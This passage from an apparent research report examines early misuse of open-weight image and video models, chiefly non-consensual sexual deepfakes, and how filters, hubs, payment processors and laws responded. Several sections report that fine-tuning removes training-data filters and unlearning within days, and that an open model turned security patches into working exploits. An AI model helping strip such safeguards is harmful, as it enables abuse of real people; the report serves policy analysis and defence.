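Training data can explain why abusers chose one model over another, but it explains less about why they wanted such images. Face-swapping software in 2017 didn't need to learn what pornography looks like, because the user supplied the video. Alibaba reported filtering NSFW material out of the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, yet hobbyists shared pornographic versions within about a day of its release. Alibaba published too little about the filter to show how thorough it was, so this case shows only that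 reported filtering didn't prevent early misuse.

### Downloads, tips and social standing

Hubs could also encourage sexual misuse by rewarding it. Wei and colleagues found that, up to December 2023, NSFW models on Civitai averaged 3.3 times as many downloads as other models, 3.2 times as many favourites and 1.9 times as much in tips.

Models of real people, by contrast, had 0.38 times the downloads of other models, 0.28 times the favourites and 0.15 times the tips. Their tips totalled 6.64 Buzz on average, or about two-thirds of a cent. Part of the gap may exist because the comparison group included checkpoints that people download whatever they intend to make. Even so, someone who wanted downloads or money on Civitai would have done better with pornography of invented people.

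Makers of deepfake models may have cared more about recognition. Wagner and Cetinic mention that Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and people who shared deepfake models tended to have more followers. But they may already have had those followers, since people who upload many models of any kind attract attention.

Forum members also reward people who share content with attention. Medeiros and colleagues found that 57% of posts sharing generated content on the board they studied drew at least one reply or reaction, and that almost 90% of the reactions to a shared LoRA were positive. This approval probably keeps people uploading, but it can also be a sign of existing demand, since members praise what they already wanted.

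Civitai's rewards can't have been the original cause, because Reddit banned communities for NSFW images made with Stable Diffusion about three months before Civitai opened. The site introduced bounties later still, and Ghosh and colleagues found that NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and others $5.30, a small difference given that individual payments commonly varied by about $10.

### Captions from a sexual image board

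Wagner and Cetinic identify a less obvious influence, the software that hobbyists use to caption their training pictures. Every picture used to train a LoRA needs a caption. Writing captions by hand is slow, so most people use a program, and its vocabulary affects which words the LoRA learns to connect with the pictures.

Two kinds of captioning program are common. One writes full sentences with a vocabulary of artists, materials and art movements, and no explicit sexual terms. The other produces short lists of tags. Its developers trained it on an anime image board whose users had applied many sexually explicit tags but comparatively few for subjects such as nature or art history. Popular training tools have the second kind built in.

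The two kinds leave different patterns in an adapter's file, so Wagner and Cetinic could look for them in Civitai's 40,000 most downloaded models. They identified the captioning program for about 11,000:

- More than 70% matched the image board's vocabulary, and 14% matched the other program.
- Among models of real people, 42.6% included tags from the image board.
- About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from the board's "sex" category.
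- About 5.6% had keywords that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors, and 2.1% had the tag "rape".

A hobbyist who trains an adapter on ordinary portraits may therefore use a vocabulary that other people developed for sorting pornographic drawings. This could make sexual output easier to get even if the hobbyist never intended it. But many of the board's tags are harmless, such as "red dress", so the 42.6% doesn't measure how many models of real people had sexual captions. The overall share is also unsurprising on a site where about a third of the models are tagged "anime".

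The captions used to train adapters can't explain the first misuse, because it didn't involve adapters. In August 2022, people made celebrity nudes by typing descriptions into the base model. The captioning vocabulary may have made later adapters more sexual, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Weak law

Many places had no clear law against sexual deepfakes in 2022, but California and Virginia did. Tech Brew (2019) reported that California had just given people the right to sue over pornographic deepfakes made without their consent, and that Virginia had extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to cover them.

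The legal status of these acts doesn't explain the order in which they appeared. If weak law determined the order, the most clearly illegal misuse should have come last, but fraud is a crime everywhere and it came early. British law already covered realistic AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and offenders probably began making it in the autumn of 2022, around the time of the first celebrity nudes. Copying an artist's style, which is often legal, also came early.

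Law seems to affect where people share the material. Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum members knew about the new laws but weren't worried by them. Some long-standing members moved their more extreme images to private chat groups, which one believed the law didn't cover. This may make the harm less visible without delaying it.

### Is this harm simply the easiest to count?

Sexual deepfakes may have been less far ahead of fraud than the records suggest, because they are easier to find. Civitai flags models of real people, and pornographic sites display deepfakes to attract visitors. Fraudsters hide their work. According to Fortune, one early corporate deepfake scam became public only because the victim's insurer publicised it.

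Sexual misuse's lead over political deception is less likely to be exaggerated, because many people looked for political fakes during the 2024 elections and found few. Counts from a single site also make the comparison fairer, because its records cover actresses and politicians in the same way. Wei and colleagues found 50,843 images made with models of actresses and 841 with models of politicians. The paper gives the politicians' share as 1.71% of deepfake images, but its total of 149,227 images implies about 0.6%.

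The audience may explain some of the sixtyfold difference, since someone who wants to mislead voters has little reason to post the result in a hobbyists' gallery. A lack of pictures can't explain it, because politicians are photographed as often as many actresses.

Sexual deepfakes can also be hard to count. *From Celebrities to Anyone* argues that earlier research overlooked many private victims. The easily counted cases mostly involve celebrities, and the true total must be higher.

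### Misogyny before technical ease

Feminist researchers start from the fact that nearly all the targets are women, which the six conditions don't explain. Famous men have just as many public photographs, and a deepfake of a man takes no more work. Yet Wei and colleagues found 3,916 models of actresses on Civitai and 717 of actors. Civitai had labelled 9.7% of the images of actresses as NSFW, compared with 3.4% of those of actors.

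Wagner and Cetinic explain this difference through misogyny. They use the word as the philosopher Kate Manne does, to mean hostile practices that keep women subordinate, whatever the people involved feel about women. In 2019 the journalist Cox similarly described harassing women as the "original, designed purpose" of deepfakes. The law professor Danielle Citron told Deeptrace that sexual deepfakes can make it hard for women to stay online, keep a job or feel safe.

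On this account, people build their values into the technology at each stage. They choose the training pictures, the captioning vocabulary, the subjects of adapters and the features of a hub, and each choice can reinforce the bias in earlier ones. Wagner and Cetinic prompted Civitai's ten most popular checkpoints with the single word "woman" and then with "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Two of Stability AI's base models showed a milder form of the same bias, so the hobbyists' versions had strengthened it. Because the test used the same random starting point throughout, it is more an illustration of the bias than a measurement of it.

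Most of the users are probably men who are attracted to women, which could explain the imbalance by itself, but not why they choose real women. Anyone can generate pornography of an invented woman with the same tools, and most people on Civitai seem to do so. Someone who insists on a classmate or colleague wants something that an invented woman can't provide. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reviews research in which the motives include power, revenge and the wish to demean or silence the victim, along with curiosity and money.

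### The reply that demand follows the tools

Many developers believe that this misuse will happen whatever they do. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who build open-source deepfake software for *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*. The software developer Ehmke summarises four arguments they gave against being responsible for its use. Two appeal to the principles of free and open software, one compares the technology to a hammer, and one is that misuse is inevitable.

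There is evidence that demand existed before the tools did, though the developers have an interest in believing this. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts on the board that *From Celebrities to Anyone* later studied, and 86.1% asked for synthetic sexual images of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. On the other board, Medeiros and colleagues found that three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that would let people make the images themselves. Demand also persisted after a major deepfake site closed in 2025.

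The people in these studies had already gathered around the tools, so the studies can't show how many would have wanted such images without forums that taught them the methods and hubs that ranked the creators. Most of the users who became creators during the study by Medeiros and colleagues had first joined in the forum's discussions, so the forum may have encouraged an interest that was weak when they arrived.

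Misogyny explains who becomes a target better than technical ease does, but technical ease better explains how fast the harm grows. Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos in 2019, after nearly two years of face-swapping. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 8,203 videos in 41 days on one board in 2026, nearly all of them AI-generated sexual content. Hostility towards women is unlikely to have grown that much in seven years. Most of the later videos were only five to eight seconds long, but many of their makers needed just one photograph.

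### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether sexual misuse arrives early or is just easier to count by recording what people request from the first hour of a release. They would have to cover sexual, political and fraudulent requests in the same way. AI Forensics came close when it collected a week of requests to an image editor, but it did so in 2026, long after such editors first appeared, and image editors are of little use for many kinds of fraud.

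Isolating the effect of training data would require two open-weight models of similar quality, released at about the same time, with only one trained on filtered data. If sexual deepfakes took weeks longer to appear with the filtered model, that would show that training data affects how soon they appear. For hub rewards, the best evidence would be a comparison of uploads before and after a hub added or removed tips or a leaderboard. Comparing different hubs is less useful because sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face also attract different people.

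The effect of captioning would be the simplest to test. Researchers could train two adapters on the same pictures of an invented character, using a different captioning program for each, and compare how often an ordinary request produces a sexual image. The effect of law is harder to isolate, because countries often pass new laws after a scandal that also changes how many people report the abuse.

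Communities whose members are mainly attracted to men could help test whether misogyny or sexual attraction better explains the pattern. If those members make sexual deepfakes of real men as often as others make them of women, attraction and easy tools could explain most of it. If they rarely do, the feminist account based on misogyny becomes much stronger. None of the studies of Civitai or the forums recorded whom users were attracted to.

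## Can developers, hubs or laws change what comes first?

Developers have the best chance of changing which misuse comes first, because they decide what a model can do at release. Model hubs and legislatures have usually acted years later. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, about 30 months after the first one appeared there, and the main American law on intimate deepfakes took full effect a year after that. Action this late can't change which misuse came first, but it may reduce how many people take part.

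### DALL-E 2 and three versions of Stable Diffusion

OpenAI kept the weights of DALL-E 2 private and filtered sexual images out of the model's training data. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished pictures and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some NSFW pictures past these controls, but there is no evidence that DALL-E 2 was used to make NCII on a large scale.

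Stability AI published the weights of the first version of Stable Diffusion, left sexual images in the training data and relied on a filter that users could switch off. For version 2, in November 2022, it published the weights again but removed adult content from the training data. It seems to have gone back to training on sexual images for SDXL in July 2023, although SDXL's technical report doesn't cover this.

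Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned versions of each model on Civitai:

| Model | Weights | Sexual images in the training data | NSFW fine-tunes | NSFW fine-tunes per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Private | Filtered out | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Open | Included | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Open | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
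| SDXL | Open | Probably included | 19,015 | 69 |

Version 1 had about 200 times as many NSFW fine-tunes as version 2, but that exaggerates the filter's direct effect, because hobbyists avoided version 2 for nearly everything. The ratios imply that version 2 had only about 930 ordinary fine-tunes, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. The ratio of NSFW to ordinary fine-tunes was less than half as high for version 2 as for version 1.

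The filter may also have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had "abandoned" it because it couldn't generate NSFW content, and another said it was also poor for celebrities and artists. Removing sexual images doesn't explain why the model would get worse at imitating painters, so something else must have changed. Kamachee and colleagues accept that differences in design or taste may explain part of the gap.

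Version 2 is good evidence that a developer can make its own model unattractive for sexual misuse. It is much weaker evidence that filtering reduced total misuse, because version 1 was still free to download and many people kept using it. SDXL, released later, did not have the same limits.

A filter on the first version might have done more, since hobbyists had no comparable open model to go back to in August 2022. They would have had to train the model to produce nudity themselves, which might have taken a few weeks or months, judging by the first sexual fine-tunes that autumn. People would still have imitated living artists, as they were already doing on Midjourney, so imitation would clearly have been the first misuse and sexual deepfakes the second.

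Keeping the weights private isn't enough to produce that order, as people's abuse of Grok, xAI's closed model, showed.

### How long does filtering last?

Filtering training data delays misuse but can't prevent it permanently. Cretu and colleagues (2025), cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that a model trained on filtered data can always learn to produce NSFW content with enough fine-tuning. It is still unclear how much fine-tuning this takes for image and video models.

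The delay also depends on whether anyone has a reason to do the work. Hobbyists could have restored sexual content to Stable Diffusion 2, but they could keep using version 1 instead. They restored it to Wan 2.1 within about a day, though Alibaba's filter may have been too weak for a fair comparison.

Only one person has to remove a safeguard if a hub then distributes the modified model, so the average user's skill is a poor guide to how long the safeguard will last.

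Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. With most methods, a small amount of further training can partly restore the ability. Newer methods hold up better. Abdalla and colleagues (2025) reported that theirs withstood up to 2,500 steps (updates to the weights) of fine-tuning on NSFW pictures, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. The test doesn't show how long this would delay someone trying to restore the ability after a public release.

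Few developers say whether they use any of these methods. Kamachee and colleagues checked the published reports on ten popular families of open video models. They found no mention of unlearning or similar safeguards, a staged release, or tests of what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. The only mention of filtering out NSFW data was one sentence in Alibaba's report. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, which said CogVideoX's training data had been through some filtering.

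These reports are also poor predictors of how people used the models. The developer of Mochi 1 described no safeguards, but hobbyists rarely used it for sexual content, while Wan became the leading model for NSFW video. Either the reports omit a lot, or a model's quality affects how people use it more than the modest safeguards developers describe.

Filtering also restricts people who harm nobody, because a model needs much the same abilities to make a sexual picture of a consenting adult as to make an abusive one.

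### Civitai's first restrictions

Civitai introduced its first major restrictions in December 2023, after 404 Media reported on abuse of the site's online generator. It began blocking requests that combined some celebrities' names with sexual terms, and automatically altering requests with mature themes to keep children out of the images. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that the generator still made sexual images of celebrities the block didn't cover.

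OctoML, which ran Civitai's generator, went further by blocking all explicit images and then ending the contract. Civitai told users almost at once that it had found a possible replacement. None of this affected people who downloaded models and ran them at home.

Before its August 2024 ban on bounties for real people, Civitai had also promised to follow child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn and another non-profit. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) gives Civitai's results from April 2024 to January 2025, which Thorn did not audit. The company said it had detected 252,511 prompts that broke the rules, or 0.027% of all requests, and had reported 178 AI-generated abuse images to the authorities. It put the accuracy of its image checks at 75% to 80%, so it may have missed some images.

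Civitai also kept a list of the models it had removed for abuse, which let it block anyone who uploaded the same file again, but only on its own site.

### Payment companies and the ban on real people

Pressure from its card payment processors finally led Civitai to change its rules. In January 2025 they told it to remove all NSFW content or lose their services, according to Civitai (2025). Civitai spent the next months trying to negotiate.

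That spring Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped creators from earning money on models of real people and made those models harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. This didn't satisfy the payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* says the site had to stop taking cards on 23 May.

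A day before the cut-off, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person. The rule covered private individuals as well as celebrities, innocent portraits as well as sexual pictures, and fan art of film characters if it looked like the actor. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removals that week.

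Civitai also blamed the law in its notice, but the payment deadline explains the timing much better. President Trump had just signed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, and the European Union's AI Act has provisions on deepfakes. The American law, however, didn't require Civitai to delete clothed portraits, and its requirements for websites wouldn't take effect for another year. Civitai also had an obvious reason to blame outsiders for an unpopular rule. Lawmakers may still have contributed indirectly by making payment companies more nervous.

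The ban didn't bring card payments back to the main site. The number of people buying Civitai's currency fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Card payments returned in October, but only on a separate site for work-safe content. This suggests that the processors objected mainly to pornography, though also to models of real people.

Payment companies can affect several hubs at once because they serve many sites. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted both pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). Such pressure works quickly, but it restricts lawful pornography of invented people in much the same way as sexual images of a real woman.

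### Deleted models return elsewhere

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where hundreds of volunteers were organising an archive. This figure includes only copies that a reporter could trace on one hub.

The archivists gave the copies meaningless names, so a casual visitor to Hugging Face couldn't find a model of an actress by searching for her name. Users had to know about a separate index. The ban therefore made the surviving models harder to find.

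Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent, though not models of real people in general. Kamachee and colleagues note that some of the models still remained online for almost five months, despite repeated requests to remove them.

Civitai's own enforcement was incomplete. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reported in February 2026 that visitors could still see old deepfake requests and the responses. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with sexual abuse imagery and found more than 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai. A suggestive name doesn't prove that a model is abusive. However, a ban on likenesses does not remove general tools for making sexual images.

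By late 2025 Civitai was automatically detecting celebrities and other real people, according to its *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). Releasebot's copy of the changelog shows that Civitai's work-safe site and its newer site for mature content were both busy in autumn 2026, with new training tools.

Civitai made some of its rules stricter and others looser. In October 2026 its work-safe site spelled out a ban on sexual content involving minors in any style. The same month, the company stopped checking users' captions for their training pictures and checked only the keyword that activates the finished adapter. Civitai had first restricted sexual content involving altered states of mind in 2025, under pressure from payment companies. In September 2026 its mature site dropped a rule against such content, though it still prohibited non-consent and the use of drugs in it. Rules that a hub adopts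 to keep a supplier may not last once the hub can do without that supplier.

### Laws on pictures and laws on tools

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Websites and apps built around users' posts had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to have pictures removed (Skadden, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, 2025). The law has been in full effect since then (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026).

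Fanvue, which sells subscriptions to creators' pages, updated its removal procedure eight days before the deadline. Its *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown Policy* (2026) cites both the American law and Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026. But a written policy doesn't show how quickly a company removes pictures, or how many victims learn that there are pictures to report.

The American law applies when someone publishes a picture or threatens to, so it has little effect on a person who makes one and shows nobody. It also isn't aimed at someone who uploads an adapter, because an adapter is a tool and not a picture. This law alone would probably have left most of Civitai's celebrity models online.

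Other laws apply to the tools. Since April 2025, Arkansas's attorney general has been able to sue the developer of an image generator used to make illegal deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. This could give developers a reason to filter training data before releasing a model, but a court would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a model that anyone can alter.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act includes a criminal offence covering tools made to generate child sexual abuse images. The European Union has taken up rules for "nudify" tools. A law of this kind can apply before anyone has found an image, which is useful when offenders keep images on private computers. But the British offence came roughly three years after the Internet Watch Foundation saw offenders advertising models made for this purpose.

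Police didn't always need new laws. In early 2025 they made dozens of arrests in an international case involving AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Kamachee and colleagues. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney seized 12 websites. Seizing a website can cut off customers who depend on it, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### Does the misuse just move?

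In May 2026 a large anonymous forum suddenly closed its board for sexual requests. *From Celebrities to Anyone* had apparently studied the same board a few months earlier. The removal duties of the Take It Down Act took effect the same month as the closure. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* (2026) examined what happened next on the forum's technology board.

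A search for 41 terms related to AI image-making found more than 36,000 posts there between 20 May and 8 September, or about 320 a day. The number rose in late June and peaked in early August. Members shared dozens of guides to running image models on their own computers. The guides rarely mentioned sexual deepfakes, but people who replied often said they wanted to make them.

Open Measures attributes the rise partly to people interested in sexual images, which is plausible but hard to confirm. The reported figures start around the time the request board closed, so they don't show how much members had discussed these tools before then. The rise also began about a month after the closure, and many of the posts were about ordinary uses of AI. A popular new model could have produced a similar peak.

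If people did move, many had to start making pictures that others used to make for them. A guide to private software helps only people with a suitable computer and some patience, so those who make their own pictures at home may be a small and determined part of the original group.

Kamachee and colleagues argue more broadly that safeguards that add this kind of friction can still help after one unsafe model is available. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and even a small obstacle may stop them. The researchers compare this with online piracy. Pirated films never disappeared, but one study found that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies.

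The comparison is imperfect because a film pirate can buy the same film legally, while someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate has no lawful substitute and may either give up or look harder. He can also easily use commercial nudify sites, so removing adapters from Civitai does little to stop him unless those sites become harder to reach too. The ban on real-person models probably did more to protect celebrities, since people who make deepfakes of them rely more on adapters.

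Early choices by developers are especially hard to reverse. LAION published its index of training pictures in March 2022 and didn't release a version without the known abuse images until August 2024. By then developers had trained Stable Diffusion models on the original, and people still use them. A safeguard added to the next model can't change the ones people already have, but it can stop a better model from making the problem worse.

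Laws and hub bans may also make it harder to measure whether they work. Public posts will fall whether people stop making sexual deepfakes or carry on in private, and researchers can't tell which happened from counts on hubs and forums. Repeated surveys of victims would be better evidence, although victims can't report deepfakes they never see.

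## What does the order predict for the next open-weight release?

If the next popular open-weight model can make realistic video of people, hobbyists will probably adapt it for sexual content within days, and someone will probably use it against a real person within weeks. Past releases of image and video models support that forecast fairly well. They provide almost no evidence about the risk of biological weapons or other rare catastrophes, because no such event has followed any release.

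### A forecast in four steps

Forecasters often start from what happened in similar past cases and only then consider what is special about the new one. For a model release, the method has four steps:

1. Choose comparable releases.
2. Note the gap between each release and the first recorded misuse.
3. Adjust for what the new model makes cheaper or easier.
4. Write down predictions with dates, so that they can turn out wrong.

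The choice of releases can bias the forecast. Journalists have dated the misuse of some models because it happened so quickly, and a list of only those models would make fast misuse look inevitable. The list should also include Mochi 1 and Stable Diffusion 2, which hobbyists rarely used for sexual content.

The known gaps are upper limits. They range from none for the first Stable Diffusion to 12 weeks for HunyuanVideo, with a gap of about a day for Wan 2.1.

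### How little four releases can show

Suppose the question is whether sexual content or imitation of real people becomes a prominent use of a model within about three months. The first Stable Diffusion, Flux, HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1 all roughly fit that description, which makes four out of four. It would be rash to conclude that the fifth is certain to follow. A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a more cautious answer. If something has happened in s cases out of n, the probability that it happens in the next case is:

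(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For four out of four, this is (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83%. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It assumes that, before any evidence, every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. On that assumption, four successes in a row still leave an 8% chance that the true rate is below 60%.

The estimate also depends on what one counts:

| Cases counted | Record | Laplace's estimate |
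|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1, Flux, HunyuanVideo, Wan 2.1 | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| The same four and Mochi 1 | 4 of 5 | 71% |
| The same four, Mochi 1 and Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 of 6 | 63% |
| The original four, treated as two independent cases | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The last row allows for the fact that the same hubs and users recur, whereas Laplace's rule treats each release as a separate trial.

The overlap matters less if the next model reaches the same community, because whatever caused the earlier misuse will probably still be there. The record is therefore a better guide to another video model than to a model that designs proteins.

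### An invented model that makes video with speech

In a hypothetical release, a developer publishes a new model's weights on 1 March 2027. The model can turn one photograph of a person and a few seconds of their voice into a short video of them talking, and it runs on a good home computer. The developer says it filtered sexual material out of the training data but reports no test of whether fine-tuning can restore it.

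The starting estimate for sexual use is between 63% and 83%. The model meets all the conditions for early misuse, such as needing only public material and no accomplice, which raises the estimate. The filter lowers it a little, though hobbyists needed only about a day to get past whatever filtering Alibaba had done for Wan 2.1. Speech changes the estimate little, since people have made sexual deepfakes without it for years.

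Speech makes a larger difference to fraud. A criminal who wants to fake a video call or celebrity endorsement may now have to combine separate tools for the face, the voice and the lip movements. This model would replace them all, which should make fraud easier.

| Deadline | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 (7 days) | A public hub hosts a version or adapter advertised for sexual video | 85% |
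| 31 March 2027 (30 days) | A news outlet or research group documents a sexual video of a real person made with the model without consent | 50% |
| 30 May 2027 (90 days) | The same | 70% |
| 30 May 2027 | A child-protection hotline names the model as a source of AI-generated CSAM | 15% |
| 30 May 2027 | Police, a bank or a regulator names the model in a fraud case | 10% |
| 30 May 2027 | Journalists trace a deceptive political video with over a million views to the model | 5% |

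These probabilities are judgements, because there are too few cases to calculate them. The figures for CSAM and fraud are low because people rarely identify the model involved, even though offenders could well be using the new model in its first week.

One way to score such forecasts is to count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference from the stated probability, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 85% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. We can't tell skill from luck with one release, but we could start to by scoring the same list of predictions for ten. Somebody also has to agree in advance to search the hubs and forums for misuse.

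### How much harm does a release add?

People can misuse a new model at once without causing much more harm than before, if older tools already let them do the same things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models or existing technology. Their method has six steps:

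1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checks seven earlier studies of different misuses against its framework for assessing risk and finds the analysis incomplete in six. It then applies the framework to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which appeared early, and to automated searches for software flaws that hackers can use to break into systems.

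For NCII, Kapoor and colleagues noted that Photoshop and face-swapping already existed, and that one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models could also be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, and people without expertise could then use the fine-tuned model. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. They thought stopping the spread of base models that run on a phone or laptop was unrealistic, but that acting against models tailored for abuse was feasible and warranted.

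The researchers judged the marginal risk low for software flaws. Attackers and defenders had long used automated tools, and in February 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They assumed, among other things, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

That second judgement is now out of date. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not reached users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Real AI-assisted attacks also rose that autumn, though some attackers used closed models. A finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models and defences of its time.

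If free tools can already produce the same video in an hour, the hypothetical video model adds mainly convenience. That still matters to unskilled users, but the model would add less than Stable Diffusion did in 2022.

A developer who compares each model only with the previous one can also miss a large increase in risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases can compound over successive releases. If each of ten releases raised abuse by 7%, abuse would almost double.

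Marginal risk also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of openness and covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### How long do defenders have?

A harm that comes late gives people time to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when it is clear that the most advanced models have, or will soon have, a dangerous ability, and ends when that ability is widely available. The first model to reach a given level may need a world-class computing cluster, but Toner writes that a gaming computer can often match it a couple of years later.

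Researchers have measured part of the buffer, the lag of open models behind closed ones:

- For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.
- Also for hacking, Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months in October 2026.
- For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
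- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones.

Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models on a test of finding known flaws, yet Epoch AI's broader index put it half a year behind. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found the earlier GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026, and Britain's AISI found the same on its shorter tasks.

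AISI adds that its simulated networks had no active defenders, and that it can't predict from its results when open models will match two unusually large advances by closed models in April 2026. Price also affects when the buffer ends. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

Institutions need much more time than a buffer of months gives them. Stable Diffusion came out about four months after DALL-E 2, and the Take It Down Act took full effect almost four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

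*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for preparing society as well as restricting models. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which explains the same framework, lists three aims: avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm and remedying its effects. For realistic talking video, a law against "nudify" services would serve the first aim. A bank could serve the second by calling customers back on a known number before it makes a large transfer. Removing sexual videos quickly and supporting victims would serve the third.

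Toner prefers this approach to trying to contain dangerous abilities indefinitely, which she thinks would be invasive and fail anyway. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also calls such restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Toner still favours modest delays to lengthen the buffer, and she accepts that it may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together.

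People also disagree about whether defenders can use the time as well as attackers can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger case for institutions with old equipment and few specialists, while Delangue's argument works best where one company can update everyone's software at once.

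### Do early harms warn of later ones?

Some researchers see early sexual misuse as a test of both model safeguards and the hubs that host the models. An open model's safeguards have the same weaknesses whether users want pornography or help with a weapon, and sexual deepfakes expose those weaknesses within days and in numbers large enough to study. If a hub takes almost five months to remove models that break its rules on sexual images, we have little reason to expect it to remove a dangerous biology model quickly.

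Hacking gives this view some support. In 2023, criminals were advertising chatbots built on open models, with little sign of success. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply about three years later, so anyone who took the advertisements as a warning had time to prepare.

But a safeguard that fails against one misuse may work against another. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which developers filtered material out of a language model's training data. Removing whole fields of science or engineering seems to create lasting gaps in a model's knowledge, while removing examples of simpler behaviour, such as toxic language, does not. Nudity may be more like the simpler behaviour, since a model that can already draw people has little more to learn. So hobbyists' success in restoring sexual content doesn't show that they could restore expert knowledge of viruses as easily. But a model trained without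 that knowledge could still answer dangerous biology questions when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper.

The opposing view is that frequent, visible harms are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Few people who would make a sexual deepfake have the materials, laboratory skill and intention to kill that a biological attack requires. Society has also had thousands of chances to learn from deepfakes, but the first biological attack could be the worst, with no smaller one before it to learn from. Toner, who opposes a strict regime of restriction, agrees that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people.

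A clean record gives little reassurance about harms as rare as mass killings. Suppose developers have released 50 powerful open models and nobody has used any of them for a mass killing. If each release carried a 1% chance of leading to one, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing none. Even at 5% per release, that chance would be about 8%. Laplace's rule gives 1/52, or about 2%, for the next release, but this estimate is above zero only because the rule adds one imaginary mass killing to the count.

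Early misuse is therefore good evidence of how quickly developers, hubs and police respond, but it helps little in estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Laboratory trials, failed attempts and the models' abilities are more informative about that risk than the number of deepfakes.

### Why the earliest harm may not be the gravest

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose that a model's early misuse harms 10,000 people every year, and count each case as one unit. Suppose also that the model creates a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cause 5 million units of harm:

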